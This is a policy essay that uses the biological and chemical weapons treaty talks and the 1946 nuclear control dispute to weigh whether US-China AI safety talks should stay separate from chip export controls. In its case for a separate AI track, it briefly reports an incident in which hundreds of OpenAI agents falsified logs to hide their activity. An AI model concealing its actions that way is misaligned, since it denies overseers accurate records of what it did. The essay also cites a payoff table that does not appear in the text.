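Governments once accepted a promise of this kind and waited roughly 21 years for it to be kept. They had first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but allowed countries to make and store them. Many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use them first. In the 1960s a disarmament committee in Geneva was looking for a stronger ban.

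In August 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons before one on chemical weapons. Its diplomats thought a joint ban would stall, because armies had used chemical weapons, held large stocks of them and would not give them up without inspections. Biological weapons were less tested in battle, and fewer generals would object to giving them up.

Britain acknowledged the drawback in its working paper, warning that somebody could secretly produce a militarily significant amount of a biological agent in a building the size of a small house or a large garage. It was therefore proposing a treaty without verification in the usual sense. As its one substitute, the British draft treaty of July 1969 provided for an investigation by the UN Secretary-General if a country complained that it had been attacked with biological weapons.

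The Soviet Union replied that the two kinds of weapon were inseparable. In September 1969 it and its allies submitted a rival draft covering both, under which each country would police itself. They argued that the Geneva Protocol had always treated the weapons together, and that banning only one would make the other look acceptable. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam at the time, so keeping chemicals on the agenda also embarrassed Washington. But twelve non-aligned members of the committee, including Sweden and India, also asked for joint treatment in August 1970.

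President Nixon had meanwhile weakened the case for a joint bargain. In November 1969 he renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, so the United States could no longer offer to give them up in exchange for anything. He extended the renunciation to toxins three months later.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Soviet delegates blamed Western resistance to a joint ban and described the new draft as a first step. Their government's real reasons are less clear. It wanted better relations with Washington, and a treaty without inspections would constrain it very little if it didn't intend to comply.

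In August 1971 the Americans and Soviets submitted identical texts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It has no inspectors and created no organisation. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The text dropped the Secretary-General's investigations and the explicit ban on use.

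States that had wanted a joint treaty got Article IX, in which each member undertakes to continue negotiations on chemical weapons "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement". The article sets no deadline and no penalty for failing.

A dispute over chemicals still delayed US approval of the biological treaty, which shows that legislators can relink issues that diplomats have separated. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back while disagreeing with the administration over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The Senate approved both agreements in December 1974.

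### How the two treaties turned out

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and took effect in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both under inspection. They must also allow routine inspections of civilian chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023. The system has weaknesses. Syria joined in 2013 and kept part of its programme hidden, but inspectors could at least find discrepancies in its declaration.

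The Soviet warning about leaving chemical weapons until later looks better in hindsight, since Iraq used them on a large scale in the 1980s and the United States resumed making them in 1987. But neither event can fairly be blamed on the separate negotiations. Iraq was already breaking the 1925 ban on use, and a joint treaty might not have been agreed by then.

The biological treaty had a much worse problem because the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept its official copies, was secretly working on biological weapons. Within about two years of signing, it founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed the work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat.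 President Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who later helped to run Biopreparat, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. This memory is self-serving, but it is consistent with a treaty that gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance or prove its own.

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to repair the treaty. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and submit to investigations. The chairman produced a complete text in the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected it, saying that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose biodefence work and company secrets. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. The negotiations collapsed, and members did not set up another working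 group on compliance until 2022.

### Did separation cause the weak verification?

This history can be read as a warning against taking the easy issue first. On that reading, governments lost their bargaining power when they settled the agreement that needed no inspections, and they went the next fifty years without inspections. In the chemical talks, states held out for more and got a real inspectorate.

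The timing makes this reading doubtful. Britain had given up on ordinary verification in its first proposal, before negotiators separated biological from chemical weapons. The Soviet joint draft had no inspections either, so a joint treaty on Soviet terms would have covered more weapons but had the same weakness. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons only in 1987, under Gorbachev. Even the 1972 SALT agreements on nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other monitoring from outside. Negotiators probably could not have secured a joint treaty with inspections in that decade.

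Western governments tolerated the gap because they saw little military value in biological weapons. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation. If another country cheated, Washington expected to be no worse off than before. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty, but its weapons programme shows that it saw considerable value in them.

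The failure of the biological weapons talks in 2001 is better evidence of how the technology affects negotiations. The Cold War was over by then, and negotiators could copy a working system for verifying the ban on chemical weapons. The talks still failed, probably in large part because peaceful and military biological laboratories look so alike.

Still, separation probably had a drawback, since negotiators might otherwise have fitted biology into the chemical treaty during the few unusually cooperative years around 1992. The treatment of toxins is slight evidence that this could have worked. Both treaties cover toxins, and the chemical convention lists two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, among the substances under its strictest controls, so inspectors have a role where the two subjects overlap. But toxins are chemicals and do not reproduce, so a virus would have been much harder to add.

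The technology and the low value that Western armies put on the weapons seem to explain most of the weakness. The main drawback of negotiating separately was probably a missed second chance around 1992. The benefit was that a ban on possessing biological weapons took effect 22 years before the one on chemical weapons. This was a reasonable trade for countries that intended to comply, but Britain and the United States overestimated how many would.

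### The 1946 dispute over bans and controls

States can also disagree about the order of steps within a single agreement. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control nuclear materials and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once that system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban the weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and controls would be worked out afterwards.

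Each side had proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had the only bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither side compromised, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

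A schedule of small, simultaneous steps might have reduced the problem, with some bombs destroyed as each group of inspectors started work. It would hardly have removed the problem, since one country would still have known how to build the weapon. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it required China to register its chips before the United States relaxed any export controls, or the other way round.

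### The AI talks of September 2026

China once insisted on negotiating AI and chips together. When China and the United States discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the lifting of US chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The Biden administration kept the controls.

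By September 2026 that condition apparently no longer applied. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for these talks. Greer later said that nobody had raised them.

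Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The official American name for the dialogue is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

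The separation is less complete than Greer's statement suggests. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He therefore discuss AI in the same talks as tariffs. Because AI is a separate agenda item without a forum of its own, the AI dialogue could easily end if the trade talks collapse.

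The summit also produced promises on tariffs, coal, fentanyl chemicals and military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). These look more like separate items than parts of a bargain, and nobody has suggested that China bought American coal in exchange for the AI hotline.

The United States and China can link different issues in one bargain when they want to, and their 2025 deal covered both chips and minerals but not AI safety. China promised to stop the flow of fentanyl chemicals, effectively end its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return the United States, among other things, delayed an export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until November 2026,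 according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that China has dropped the subject mainly because it is more confident of supplying itself. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year, and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, also points to domestic politics, which make it hard for either government to be seen giving way on chips. If China is confident of supplying itself, it may never again offer much for American chips, but it could raise the subject again if it is only avoiding it because it is awkward.

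### What the November round produced

Both sides had fairly concrete plans for November. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, said the governments needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen to a side that failed to do so.

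The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The timing was an unplanned test of whether talks on AI could continue despite a dispute over chips.

The talks survived but produced little. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

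VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations the agreement covers or how anyone would monitor compliance. President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader but rests on one official's television interview.

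The formal dialogue was a separate event. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set it for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result. The incident channel therefore remained an agreement in principle, and there was no public definition of an incident.

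China kept its complaint about chips in the trade talks. Its commerce ministry said the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A researcher at the ministry said Beijing was being patient and still had many options.

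One month is weak evidence that separation works. China had other reasons for restraint, since the trade truce runs only until 10 January and the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing as relying on Xi's rapport with Trump to stop further controls. The end of the truce would be a harder test of whether the AI talks can stay separate.

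### The case for a separate AI track

An incident channel benefits both countries without requiring concessions from either, so linking it to chips can only put it at risk. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack, and U.S. officials would want to tell them that they were not. Such a scenario is plausible after the Hugging Face incident, in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

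A channel that closes whenever tariffs rise would probably be closed when the two countries needed it most. Triolo thinks this channel could remain useful in tense periods, but says much depends on how it protects sensitive information.

Negotiating AI separately also lets talks advance as fast as their own preparations allow, and those preparations are mostly domestic. Triolo told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. An AI-specific rule therefore has to come before the international agreement can do much. The American state laws send these reports to state offices, so federal officials can't share them with the other government unless they also receive them.

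The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The state laws leave out most thefts of models, but China might well want to hear about one, and the United States might not want to admit it. Settling the definition could take months even if the governments don't negotiate over H200 chips at the same time.

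Easy agreements may make harder ones possible. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says that results on simple issues such as farm trade can build trust before the parties turn to AI and chips. The biological weapons treaty is a mixed precedent. It committed governments to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and they eventually agreed on a treaty, but the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons work under the first treaty can't have built much trust for the second.

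Some experts doubt that a larger agreement is possible now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan calls a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, insisting on a larger agreement would sacrifice the hotline without gaining anything in return.

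### The case for a wider bargain

A separate track works less well for limits on training, because they would burden the two countries unequally. A cap agreed while American developers are ahead would look to Chinese leaders like a way to preserve that lead, much as the Baruch Plan looked to Soviet leaders like a way to preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons. China would want something in return, most likely access to computing power.

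The new chip rule may have made that access more valuable. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling (Hindustan Times). The US government is now trying to close both routes. An offer to reopen some of the rented capacity would be worth far more to Chinese developers than permission to buy H200s, which Bessent says have drawn few orders.

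This bargaining power probably won't last. In the table at the start of this section, B accepts the pair because it gains 3 from chip access and loses 1 from the AI limit. If China's own chips improve until foreign access is worth less than 1 to it, China would reject the package. Waiting helped in the chemical talks because a Soviet leader who would accept inspections eventually came to power, but waiting on chips may leave the United States with nothing to offer.

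Chips are also a strange thing to offer in exchange for a limit on AI, since they give the other side more of what the agreement is trying to control. Renting them out would reduce that problem. Chinese developers could use American chips at data centres in a country such as Malaysia, and the data centre operators would keep the usage records that inspectors need. If China broke the agreement, the operators could end its access the same day, which would be impossible with chips already in China. But China would have to let outsiders monitor some of its most valuable research, and it may well decide to use slower chips at home instead.

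The American side of the bargain would be just as hard to deliver. Greer said in September that the United States had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. Members of the new Congress want to tighten them, and the defence bill already contains chip measures that the president could not simply trade away. If Congress values the chip controls at 4 instead of 1, an AI limit worth 3 no longer makes up for losing them.

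The governments can combine the two approaches if they are careful about what they link. They should set up the incident channel now and agree to keep it open during trade and other disputes. They can also handle exchanges about testing models before release separately, since both countries gain from them. They should negotiate a training limit together with chip access and inspections. DNA screening should stay out of that negotiation, because each country can require it at home without waiting for the other.

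Article IX shows the risk of linking the two stages with only a promise to negotiate "in good faith". The promise kept the subject on the agenda, but states still waited two decades. An agreement on the incident channel could instead set a date for opening talks on training limits and chips, and name who will lead them. The date would not guarantee a result, but it would be obvious if states missed it.
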